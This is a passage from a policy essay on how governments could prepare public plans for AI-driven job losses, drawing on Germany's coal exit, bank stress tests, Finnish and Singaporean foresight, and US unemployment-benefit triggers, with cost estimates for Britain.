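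The European Commission examined whether the payment to RWE was too generous and took more than two years to approve it.

The institutes' most surprising finding is probably that Lusatia and parts of the Central German district would face serious trouble even without the coal exit, because their working-age population is shrinking. The plan was meant to replace lost jobs, but these areas may run short of people to fill the new ones. According to the progress report, a Lusatian center for synthetic fuels had 33 staff in May 2025 against a target of about 61, mainly because it could not find suitable people. The institutes therefore want more of the money to go toward training people, attracting skilled migrants and making workplaces easier to reach.

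Outsiders can make these criticisms because the law requires regular reports to parliament. Since April 2026 they can also look up the spending in a public database, which IWH's *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026) describes. British law on climate adaptation also requires ministers to report, but it provides no budget for outsiders to check.

### Votes in Lusatia

The plan does not seem to have won over voters in Lusatia. In the February 2025 federal election, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which opposes the coal exit, won nearly 47% of the party vote in Görlitz, a constituency that contains part of the Lusatian coalfield. Its national share was about 21%. But the AfD had already won the seat in 2017, the year before the government appointed the commission, and it is strong across eastern Germany, including in places that never had a mine. So the coal exit cannot be the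 main cause of the AfD's support, although it may have added votes.

The result also doesn't show that the aid was politically useless, since support for the AfD might have been higher without it. The evaluators list voting behavior among the subjects they should study. Blame avoidance could also explain some of the disappointment. The commission protected only the groups that took part in it, and the parties outside the government had no members of parliament on it, so they were free to attack the deal. Voters in Lusatia have also seen few finished projects. By the end of 2024, the states had completed 16, worth €18 million in total.

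### What does not carry over to AI

A government that wanted to copy this plan for AI would not know what date to announce. It would also have to guess which occupations will shrink and by how much, whereas German officials could count coal jobs from company records. AI job losses will come from separate hiring decisions by thousands of employers, and ministers cannot offer to delay those decisions until 2038.

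The allowance would miss many of the people AI affects. American payroll data show the clearest gap among workers aged 22 to 25, and a payment that starts at 58 does nothing for a graduate who has not been hired. The allowance relied on most of the coal workforce being close enough to retirement for the state to support them until their pensions began. A 30-year-old accountant would need income for a few years and then a new career, and that kind of support is harder to design and cost.

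If AI displaced 1% of Germany's 32.8 million employees, 328,000 people would lose their jobs, ten times the direct coal workforce. An allowance with the same cost per worker as the coal one would total about €50 billion. The losses would also be spread across cities, so a railway to one district would help few of the people affected.

A commission on AI job losses would also be harder to fill with the right members. Coal workers had a union that could speak for them and deliver their consent. Most office workers have no such union, and people who have yet to apply for their first job have no organization at all. Groups with little representation risk being outvoted, as in 2019, when the villagers who feared losing their homes had one seat on the coal commission and lost 27 to one.

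### What does carry over

A commission could still share responsibility for an AI plan if its task were to agree on rules instead of a date. Employers, unions and local governments could negotiate who would get help, for how long and who would pay, even while economists still disagreed about the size of the losses. Opposition parties would need seats on the commission because any trigger for aid might be met under a different government. The American research hub on AI and work has no union among its founding partners, so it would be poorly suited to negotiate for workers.

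A different form of the income guarantee could also work for AI job losses. Coal workers knew in 2020 what they would receive if their plant closed in 2035, so they could take out a mortgage or decide against moving. A general promise to replace part of lost pay would give office workers some of the same security without the government having to predict who would need it.

Regional funding is the hardest part to copy, because the German law names its regions and an AI law could not. An AI law could instead reserve money for any district where employment fell by a set amount. Lusatia's unfilled posts suggest that officials should first find out whether a district lacks jobs or workers, since a new research center would help only with a shortage of jobs.

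## Published bad scenarios: stress tests, Finland and Singapore

German ministers announced job losses that they were going to cause themselves. A government that published a scenario of mass AI job losses would be describing something that might never happen, and it might fear that publishing the scenario would help cause the losses. Central banks have been testing this fear for years by regularly publishing scenarios of a severe recession that include an unemployment rate.

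Governments publish bad scenarios for stress tests, which check whether an institution or policy would survive them. In banking, the regulator invents a recession and estimates how much each bank would lose in it.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors suspected that some of the largest American banks were insolvent but could not tell which. The Treasury and the bank regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. In the worse of their two scenarios, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010.

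Regulators usually keep what they know about individual banks secret, since bad news can start a run. This time they published results for each bank, because investors had stopped believing general assurances. They released their methods two weeks earlier so that analysts could check the calculations. On May 7 they announced that the 19 banks could lose a further $600 billion by the end of 2010, and that ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion.

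No bank run followed. All but one of the ten, the car lender GMAC, raised the money without new help from the Treasury. Banks found it easier to borrow. The price of insurance against a big bank's default fell, and banks sold bonds without a government guarantee. In June the Treasury let ten banks repay $68 billion of earlier rescue money. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later called the test a turning point in the crisis. But he had helped run it, and bank shares had been recovering since March, so the test was probably only part of the reason for the recovery.

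The Treasury had also promised in February to buy shares in any bank that could not raise money privately, so when investors learned the size of a bank's shortfall, they already knew who would cover it. The British government's AI scenarios came with no such promise.

### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied share prices around the release of the 2009 stress test results. Investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much, and shares fell at banks with larger gaps than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later found that results from the 2009 test and its successors moved share prices and increased trading, especially for riskier banks. The results gave investors new information, which they used to distinguish between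 banks rather than abandon them all.

Disclosure has done harm in other cases. In 1932 newspapers began printing the names of banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal rescue agency. Sriya Anbil, a Federal Reserve economist, found that the named banks lost 5% to 7% more deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. The list made particular banks look weak and came with no promise to their depositors. Fairbourne's homeowners were in a similar position after 2014.

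European regulators made a different mistake in July 2010. They tested 91 banks, failed only seven and put the total capital shortfall at €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Investors took the next round of results, in 2011, less seriously, and their doubts were justified. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed that round and collapsed within three months.

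The economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon built a model of this choice. Disclosure helps good banks borrow, but it can also set off runs on bad ones. A government with enough money to stop a run can reveal a lot, and may end up spending less by doing so, while one without it does better to reveal little. By the same reasoning, a finance ministry that knows it could not pay for a response to AI job losses has a respectable motive for staying silent about them.

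### Ten percent unemployment, every year

The latest scenarios are about as frightening as anything a labor ministry would publish.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2025 test | 10% | 7.8% |
| Federal Reserve, 2026 test | 10% | 4.6% |
| Bank of England, 2025 test of banks | 8.5% | 5% |
| Bank of England, June 2026 exercise on private markets | 7.5% | 4% |

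The Federal Reserve (2026) published its current scenario on February 4. In it, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, which in a labor force of about 170 million would put more than 9 million more Americans out of work. The 2025 scenario had the same peak (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed received five comments when it consulted the public on a draft of the 2026 scenario. Few people outside banking read such consultations, so this is weak evidence that the public was calm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing a 10% unemployment rate alarms the country.

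The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a scenario in which unemployment almost doubles, to a level last seen after the 2008 crisis. When the results came out that December, the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* covered the scenario in part of one sentence while reporting that the banks would survive it. Bank shares were up that morning, according to Newsio (2025), though the Bank of England had also relaxed the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

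### Why nobody panics

A stress-test figure is almost no guide to what the central bank expects. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (De Lucchi, 2026) explains that the Fed's tests assume unemployment of at least 10% whatever the outlook. Seeing 10% again therefore gives readers no cause for alarm. A British minister who published the same number once, in an unusual year, would give the impression of knowing something the public didn't.

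The timing of the scenarios is also uninformative, because stress tests follow a regular schedule. Under the calendar it proposed in 2025, the Fed publishes draft scenarios by October 15 and final ones by February 15, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its scenarios every year, American Banker (2026) reported. The Bank of England now runs its full bank stress test every two years.

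In the United States, officials also use the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio to set its buffer, the extra capital it must hold to absorb losses. The buffer equals that fall plus a year of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. This formula settles in advance what the government will do about the bad scenario. Suppose dividends come to 0.8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If the test projects a fall of 2.8 points, the average for 2024, the bank must hold 3.6%, or $36 billion on risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion. If it projects 1.6 points, the average for 2026, the sum is 2.4% and the minimum applies.

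Publishing scenarios also lets outsiders criticize them. De Lucchi complains that the Fed always assumes interest rates fall in a recession, so its test misses a slump in which inflation keeps them high. The Bank of England's June scenario includes such a slump, with interest rates and inflation both peaking at 7%.

Headlines can still be lurid. City AM covered the June scenario under the title *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon (2026)). Reuters described it in a few plain sentences and pointed out that it was not a prediction (Milliken (2026), in *Bank of England tests private credit's resilience against severe recession*). There is no sign that either report changed anyone's behavior.

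The same Bank faced much harsher criticism in November 2018, after members of parliament asked for its analysis of Brexit. It published a scenario for a disorderly departure from the EU in which unemployment reached 7.5%, the same peak as in June 2026. The Bank said then too that this was a scenario, not a forecast. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a leading Brexit supporter, called it "Project Hysteria", and others accused the Bank of campaigning. No bank run or collapse in spending followed, but the Bank's governor had to spend days defending the work.

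The two scenarios had the same author, disclaimer and unemployment rate, but the 2018 one was relevant to a decision that parliament was about to make, and it appeared outside the normal routine. A scenario for AI job losses would probably be closer to the Brexit case, since ministers are encouraging firms to adopt AI while their critics object. Publishing one is therefore more likely to cause a political row than a panic, so the fear of self-fulfilling announcements seems to be partly a wish to avoid blame.

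### Panic in disasters and caution in the shops

Sociologists have studied panic since the 1950s and have found little of it. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in Ohio, spent decades examining floods, fires and explosions. He found that people were frightened but seldom fled blindly or abandoned others. They mostly looked for information, then for their families. Residents of Hawaii did much the same in January 2018, when officials sent a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that the people most prone to panic are often officials, who withhold information because they expect the public to panic.

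Written warnings attract even less attention. Most people never heard that Britain's 2023 public register of national risks put the chance of a new pandemic at 5% to 25% and the possible death toll at 840,000.

This research is mainly about physical danger. Economic scares work differently, because withdrawing money from a shaky bank is sensible. In September 2007 depositors queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, after the BBC reported that the lender had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. The queues ended soon after the government guaranteed the deposits.

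For jobs, the nearest equivalent is a household that puts off buying a car. Olivier Coibion and colleagues gave randomly chosen European households different information about how uncertain economic forecasts were, and those who became more uncertain spent less over the following months. This is probably the best evidence in favor of official silence. Suppose a published AI scenario led a third of British households to cut their spending by 1%. Household spending is about 60% of the economy, so output would fall by 0.2%, or about £6 billion a year, which is a real cost but small next to a severe shock.

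The experiment tested bad news without any offer of help. People save less against unemployment when benefits are better. Eric Engen and Jonathan Gruber estimated in 2001 that halving American unemployment benefits would raise the average worker's financial savings by 14%. Publishing a scenario with a credible promise of income support might therefore frighten people less than publishing the scenario alone. Many people are also already worried. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

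### The Bank of England's AI exercise

Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported on March 5 that the Bank planned to war-game a full-blown AI shock, amid fears that the technology would eliminate vast numbers of jobs. According to one unnamed person, the Bank would also consider adding the results to its stress tests to capture a surge in defaults by households and companies.

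Four weeks later the Bank confirmed part of it in a letter to Meg Hillier, who now chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what AI would do. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge. She said the Bank was analyzing scenarios to understand the range of plausible economic outcomes from AI, and would use them to make sure its stress tests covered that range. The seven-page letter does not mention jobs or unemployment.

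In the Bank of England's June exercise, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), a shortage of hardware and expensive energy slow the development of new AI models, so the expected productivity gains arrive late. Fear of disruption by AI also pushes down the shares of software firms. Unemployment rises because of a trade shock and is still around 7% after five years. The Bank assumes that governments, already deep in debt, have little room for new large-scale help and that spending rises mainly through automatic stabilizers, the benefits and tax relief that grow by rule in a downturn. If that is realistic, governments have a strong reason to settle the rules for those benefits beforehand.

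In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not decided. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned about the debt behind AI investment and about AI agents that are hard to control. The Bank will also add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but that test is about cyberattacks.

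Nine months after the first report, the Bank does not appear to have published a scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment. Scenario analysis takes time, so it may still be working on one, and Breeden did not promise to release it. But the Bank has published bad scenarios many times and risks little by doing so. If its AI scenario stays private for another year or two, the reason will probably be that the staff could not settle on credible numbers or thought the subject too political.

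### What anticipatory governance means

Anticipatory governance is the general name for institutions and routines that use studies of possible futures to inform present decisions. Three versions are common, and they differ mainly in who is supposed to do the anticipating.

Leon Fuerth, former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, described anticipatory governance as a system of institutions, rules and norms for using foresight to reduce risk and respond to events earlier. He focused on the center of government. His 2012 proposals for the White House, written with Evan Faber, would have connected foresight to policymaking and added feedback so that officials learned whether their expectations had been right. David Guston of Arizona State University focused on new technologies such as nanotechnology. He describes anticipatory governance as a capacity spread through society to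 manage a technology while that is still possible, and says it depends on foresight, public engagement and cooperation between social scientists and engineers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, prefers the term "anticipatory innovation governance", by which it means exploring possibilities, experimenting and learning continuously.

Fuerth's version is the easiest to test because it predicts that foresight will affect decisions. A scenario that changes no budget, law or standing instruction would fail that test.

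### Finland

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a depression that pushed unemployment above 16%, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from parties across parliament. Once every four-year term, the prime minister's office produces a Government Report on the Future, which usually looks ten to twenty years ahead, and the committee writes parliament's reply. Between reports, the committee studies new technologies and advises other committees. It does not normally handle bills or the budget.

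British ministers can disown their officials' scenarios, but each Finnish government has to issue a report in its own name and hear parliament's response. Because Finnish ministers have to raise awkward subjects on a set schedule, they cannot easily be blamed for doing so.

Juha Sipilä's center-right government devoted its report to how technology was changing work. The first part, in 2017, described the change, and the second, in 2018, proposed responses, with an emphasis on adult education. In 2021 the next government opened a national center for continuous learning, which pays for training for working-age people. The report may have helped, but unions, employers and the OECD had been asking for something similar, so nobody can say that the center opened because of it.

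Finland's best-known success in preparedness came instead from government stockpiles that date back to the Cold War. The law requires them, and a levy on energy pays for them. In 2020 Finland could draw on them for masks and other protective equipment when most of Europe had run out. The agency responsible still faced blame because some of the masks were old, and its head lost his job after buying unsuitable new ones from China.

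Finland publishes the futures reports, the committee's replies and most of the expert evidence, but committee meetings are normally closed and the size and location of the stockpiles are secret. This is nearly the reverse of Britain's approach during the Cygnus affair. Finns cannot check how many masks the state holds, but they know it has a legal duty to hold them.

In 2022 the OECD reviewed Finland's foresight system at the government's request. It praised the work but found it poorly connected to decisions, especially on budgets. Finnish unemployment was about 10% by late 2025, among the highest in the European Union. Foresight reports could hardly have prevented that, but they evidently do not guarantee that a labor market will adapt.

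### Singapore

Singapore's defense ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, with methods borrowed from the oil company Shell, and the rest of the government adopted them in the 1990s. In 2009 the government set up a dedicated unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, which is now part of the prime minister's office. It trains officials, scans for early signs of change and helps write national scenarios every few years.

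The unit publishes essays and reports on its conferences. The full national scenarios circulate mainly inside government, though summaries of some are public. Singapore has no freedom-of-information law, so outsiders cannot request the rest or tell whether ministers have studied mass job losses from AI.

For decades Singapore's government refused to pay unemployment benefits, arguing that they would weaken people's motivation to work. In April 2025 it started the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme, which pays up to S$6,000 (about US$4,700) over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily. Payments start at S$1,500 in the first month and drop to S$1,250 and then S$1,000 (Salim (2025), in *Over 1,000 Applicants Get Nod for Jobseeker Support Scheme*). Recipients have to look for work or train.

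The conditions are fairly strict. Applicants must be at least 21, have worked in Singapore for at least six of the past twelve months and have earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less, according to Workforce Singapore's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*. According to the government's *Factsheet on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*, they must also live in a home whose yearly rent the tax authority estimates at S$31,000 or less. Permanent residents became eligible in early 2026.

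The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025) reported that officials approved almost 2,900 applications, or 40%, between April and August. By the end of the year the scheme had helped more than 3,500 people, and over 1,800 of them had found new jobs (Ministry of Manpower, 2026). Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have found jobs anyway. Ministers had expected about 60,000 people a year to be eligible, so take-up looks low.

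The scheme's earnings limit is close to the median full-time wage, so it currently excludes many of the accountants, programmers and managers whose work AI can already do. Batam News Asia (2026) reported in April that unions and analysts have proposed raising the limit to S$7,600 and that the ministry has promised a review.

The head of the national union federation said the change of mind on benefits followed some ten years of negotiation with the manpower ministry, according to MAJU, a Singaporean youth and labor policy group. The foresight unit's scenarios may have influenced officials during those years, but negotiation is the better-documented cause. Like the German coal deal, the scheme came from a government bargaining with a union that could get its members to agree.

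In 2026 Singapore's public statements on AI and jobs have mostly been about skills. People who take selected AI courses will get six months' free use of premium AI tools, and the government is merging its skills and employment agencies (Mothership (2026)). Asked in September about widening support for jobseekers, the Ministry of Manpower described the existing payments and job services (*Written Answer to PQ on JS Scheme Wraparound Support* (2026)). The government does not appear to have published a trigger for raising payments or extending them to more people if layoffs surged.

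The fear of self-fulfilling announcements also came up in Singapore this year. Members of parliament asked for a law requiring firms to give advance notice of layoffs. Tan See Leng, the manpower minister, replied that it could push firms to finish layoffs faster and negotiate less, and that firms worried about leaks of market-sensitive information, according to the Union of Security Employees. The argument has some force for a single company, whose customers and best staff may leave once word gets out, but it does not apply to a national plan that names no company.

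### Does foresight improve decisions?

Supporters of anticipatory governance rely heavily on case studies, and much of the material comes from officials who run foresight units and have an interest in reporting success. Researchers also tend to study governments that are famous for foresight, so they rarely see the ones that set up a unit and got nothing from it.

A few experiments have tested planning and forecasting methods. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave management students a business decision and found that those who used scenario planning made better choices and were less swayed by how the problem was worded. In forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies, about an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%. These results suggest that the methods can improve individual judgment. But the students had no voters to answer to,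 and the forecasters mostly predicted events within a year, so the results are little help in predicting whether a cabinet will fund a program for 2035.

An accurate forecast can also fail to prompt preparation. In November 2008 the US National Intelligence Council published a report on the world in 2025 that described a new respiratory virus, possibly from China, spreading globally. The report caused no panic, but it also did not lead to adequate stocks of masks. Publishing it was harmless mainly because hardly anyone who controlled a budget felt obliged to respond.

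Critics reasonably ask whether a large, quarrelsome country can learn from Finland and Singapore. Each has about six million people, so officials, employers and unions often know each other personally. Finns also trust their government more than people in most rich countries do, which makes it easier to publish a grim official report. In Singapore, the People's Action Party has governed since 1959. Its ministers can expect to be in office when a slow problem arrives, so they have reason to prepare for it. But they face little opposition, so they have less reason to make the preparations public.

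The objection is much stronger against Singapore than against Finland, where coalitions regularly lose office and each new government still has to write the report. It is also weak against stress tests. The United States is large and divided, and its people distrust its institutions, but its central bank still publishes a scenario with 10% unemployment every year.

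## What a public plan for AI job losses would contain

The Federal Reserve's yearly scenario matters to banks because a formula uses it to set how much capital they must hold. A public plan for AI job losses would need a similar link between an event and a response. It would have six parts, and the cases so far suggest what goes wrong when one is missing.

| Part | What it settles | What happens without it |
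|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which minister answers for the response | Britain's AI minister announces a plan, but other ministers control benefits, colleges and taxes |
| Trigger | Which statistic, at what level, starts and stops the help | Politicians argue in the middle of the crisis, as Congress did when the $600 supplement ran out |
| Payments | Who qualifies, for how much, and which records prove it | Officials find the gaps when people already need the money for rent |
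| Partners | What employers, unions, colleges and councils will do | They start preparing only when the layoffs start |
| Money | The likely cost and who pays | A plan exists on paper and departments cannot carry it out |
| Tests | How often officials rehearse and when they publish the results | Nobody outside government can tell whether the plan works |

Officials can do a lot of this in private. They can draft a bill, as they did after Exercise Cygnus, choose which payroll records to use, and repair the computers that make the payments.

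Partners outside central government need to see the plan. A college may need a year to hire teachers and fill a new course, and a union cannot negotiate layoff terms around a benefit it doesn't know about. A government could publish the rules on who gets help and still keep some details private, such as its checks for fraud.

### Planning for abilities instead of forecasts

Emergency planners usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. This works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. In capability-based planning, a method military planners developed, governments start with many different scenarios and work out what they would have to be able to do in each. They then invest first in the abilities that many scenarios require, or that nothing else could replace.

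In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit every combination of answers. They did this to avoid collecting only scenarios that were in the news. American emergency planners once built a list of national capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and the list leaned toward terrorism as a result.

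The researchers ended up with 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI model. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it would help, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without that capability. They then scored how effective it would be and how much it would harm others.

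Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. In most cases a government would have needed to prepare beforehand. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilizing institutions mattered in only 4% of scenarios. They present these results as an illustration of the method, which is all such a small sample can support.

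A public plan for AI job losses would name who is responsible for the response. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, but no body is responsible for working out what AI would require across departments. Researchers suggest choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which costs very little.

The paper's four kinds of crisis do not include mass job loss, and its method shows which abilities a government should have but not when to start spending on them.

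A planner could apply the same approach to the five futures in Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030*. On a rough reading, faster data on hiring by age and occupation would help in all five. Support for people who have never held a job would help in four, as would topping up the pay of people who can find only worse jobs. A benefits system that can take on a million more claimants would matter only in the two severe futures, but it would have no substitute there. A government could start on the first three without deciding which future is most likely. These counts depend on which scenarios the office chose to write, however, and it wrote only five.

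### RAND's 26 games

Exercises can also reveal missing abilities. Between April 2025 and May 2026, the American research organization RAND ran 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. Both involved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most mental work.

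Players in nearly every game in *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The players also described the capabilities and playbooks they thought a government would need.

These 26 games are weaker evidence than they may seem. The people who write a scenario decide how fast jobs disappear, so a finding that the safety net would fail depends partly on their choices. The games also repeated two scenarios, so they did not produce 26 independent findings, and people who accept an invitation to a game about AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier set of exercises in the series, in which players discussed a crisis with a simulated national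 security adviser as chair. Such discussions can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but they cannot show whether a benefits website would keep working.

A government could test its payment system by running 100,000 invented claims, including some from graduates and the self-employed, through a copy of it. It could then publish how long the system took to pay the claims and how many it wrongly refused.

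### A trigger that has existed since 1970

The United States already has a trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under the Extended Benefits program, people who have used those up can get 13 to 20 more weeks if unemployment in their state is high enough.

The default test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers. As People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) explains, the extra weeks start only if both of these conditions hold over 13 weeks:

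- the insured rate is at least 5%, and
- it is at least 1.2 times its average in the same weeks of the two previous years.

States can also adopt looser tests. One is met whenever the insured rate reaches 6%, regardless of earlier years. Another uses the ordinary unemployment rate, which counts everyone looking for work, and is met when that rate is at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in one of the two previous years.

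The comparison with earlier years separates a recession from a state's usual level of unemployment, but it would work badly for AI job losses, which may build up slowly and last. Suppose a state's insured rate starts at 4% and rises by half a point a year. When it reaches 5%, the average of the two previous years is 4.25%, so the ratio is 1.18. The ratio falls to 1.14 when the rate reaches 6%, and the extra weeks would never start under the default test.

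Suppose the insured unemployment rate jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there. The ratio is 3 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. In the third year it is 1, and the extra weeks stop even though unemployment has not fallen. The insured rate can also fall while people are still out of work, because it does not count anyone whose regular benefits have run out.

The program has had both problems in practice. *Time to Fix the Federal Unemployment Benefits Program* (2002) reports that only a handful of states qualified for extra weeks of benefits in mid-2002, when unemployment was near 6%. Its publisher, the National Employment Law Project, campaigns for workers, so it had an interest in showing the program at its worst. But Congress itself had to loosen the rule after the 2008 financial crisis. It let states compare current unemployment with three earlier years instead of two, and extended that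 option through 2013 (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

Arizona's extra weeks of unemployment benefits ended on December 12, 2020, when the state's unemployment rate was still 7.4%, according to the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020). Its insured unemployment rate had dropped to about 4.2%, below the 5% minimum. The overall unemployment rate was still more than 50% above its level in either of the two previous years, so Arizona would have kept the extra weeks if it had used the test based on that rate.

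Because the triggers work so poorly, Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Temporary laws can be more generous than the permanent program, but they depend on Congress agreeing in time.

A better trigger for AI would compare current figures with a fixed year before the losses began, so that lasting unemployment did not become part of the baseline. It would also use the share of people in work, perhaps separately for those under 25, because that share reflects graduates who cannot find a first job and workers who have stopped looking. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a Washington policy group, proposes benefits that expand automatically when layoffs spike, but a trigger based on layoffs would miss firms that stop hiring.

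### What three more points would cost Britain

A plan also needs a cost estimate. The British example below combines current tax and benefit rates with some invented figures.

Britain's labor force is about 36 million, so each extra percentage point of unemployment means 360,000 more people out of work. This example assumes that 70% of them claim Universal Credit, since people with more than £16,000 in savings are ineligible, as are some whose partners earn too much. A single person aged 25 or over gets about £425 a month, or £5,100 a year. The example also assumes that 40% of claimants receive help with rent, averaging £6,000 a year, and that everyone who lost a job had been earning £35,000. At that salary, income tax and national insurance from the worker and the employer come to about £10,800 a year.

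| | One point | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Extra unemployed people | 360,000 | 1.08 million |
| New Universal Credit claimants | 252,000 | 756,000 |
| Benefits per year | £1.9 billion | £5.7 billion |
| Lost income tax and national insurance per year | £3.9 billion | £11.6 billion |
| Total per year | £5.8 billion | £17.3 billion |

The total is about £16,000 for each extra unemployed person, more than the round £10,000 used earlier for the 2030 scenarios, mainly because it includes employers' national insurance. A three-point rise would take unemployment from 4.6% to 7.6%, still below the peak after the 2008 crisis.

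Lost tax makes up two thirds of the cost, and it would be larger if AI mostly displaced well-paid office workers. If those workers had earned £50,000 each, the lost tax for three points would be £18.6 billion. The government might recover some of it, since a firm that saves on wages pays 25% corporation tax on any extra profit. It would recover much less if the savings went to an American AI company. The United States has a similar problem, because taxes on labor supply about two thirds of federal revenue (Wenger 2026, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*).

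The Treasury would face nearly all of this cost with or without a published plan, because the benefits are already law and the tax revenue would be lost anyway. A plan would add only the cost of extra help. Paying each of the 1.08 million people a further £500 a month for six months would cost £3.2 billion, less than a fifth of the £17.3 billion.

Staff could be harder to find than money. If one job center adviser can look after 100 people (another invented figure), 756,000 new claimants would need about 7,600 more advisers. The Department for Work and Pensions hired 13,500 advisers during the pandemic but did not finish until about a year after the first lockdown. The claims system could probably cope, as it did in 2020, unless someone had knocked it offline.

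### Which measures can wait until needed

The main proposals for helping displaced workers differ in whether a parliament could pass them now and leave them unused until a trigger.

| Measure | Can it lie dormant? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Yes | A working payment system and a sound trigger |
| Wage insurance | Mostly | Reliable records of people's old and new pay |
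| Negative income tax | Partly, if it starts small | Up-to-date income records and a large source of money |
| Retraining | No | Teachers, courses and employers with vacancies |

**Unemployment insurance** is the easiest part to prepare because it already exists and nobody has to prove that AI caused a job loss (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). A law could raise or extend payments once unemployment passed a set level. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also makes unemployment insurance the priority if unemployment reaches 10%. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it gains if taxpayers bear the cost of supporting them.

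People are known to search harder for work when their benefits are about to end, so longer benefits can delay that effort. This drawback matters less when jobs are scarce. A bigger problem in the United States is that many people never apply for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied.

**Wage insurance** helps people who find a new job that pays less. An American program for workers displaced by trade paid half of the difference for up to two years to those aged 50 or older. Under the same formula, someone who went from £45,000 to £31,000 would receive £7,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite research that found the payments substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. Congress let the program lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 30, 2022 can join.

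A dormant version would have to define who qualifies. Limiting eligibility to people who lost their jobs because of AI would require officials to decide why each job disappeared, which would often be impossible. Covering everyone who is laid off would cost more and would pay people in industries that were doing well. The economists suggest a middle course that bases eligibility on evidence such as a mass layoff or a shrinking occupation.

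Under a **negative income tax**, the government pays people whose income falls below a threshold instead of taxing them. With a threshold of £12,000 and a rate of 50%, someone with no income would get £6,000 a year, and someone earning £8,000 would get £2,000. A new system of this kind would be hard to set up in advance and leave unused, because it would have to fit with every existing tax and benefit. But Universal Credit already works in a similar way, with conditions attached, and its payments fall by 55p for each extra £1 a claimant earns. British ministers could therefore write higher payments and a lower withdrawal rate into law now, to take effect when the trigger is met.

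Google DeepMind, an AI developer, has published two works titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026), who both work at DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies, partly on their feasibility and how well they hold up across scenarios. The other, a research paper, uses an automated method to assess 24 measures and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. DeepMind has an interest in remedies that let firms keep adopting AI while the state supports the people affected. The recommendation could still be sound, but an automated rating is little evidence of how a policy would work in practice.

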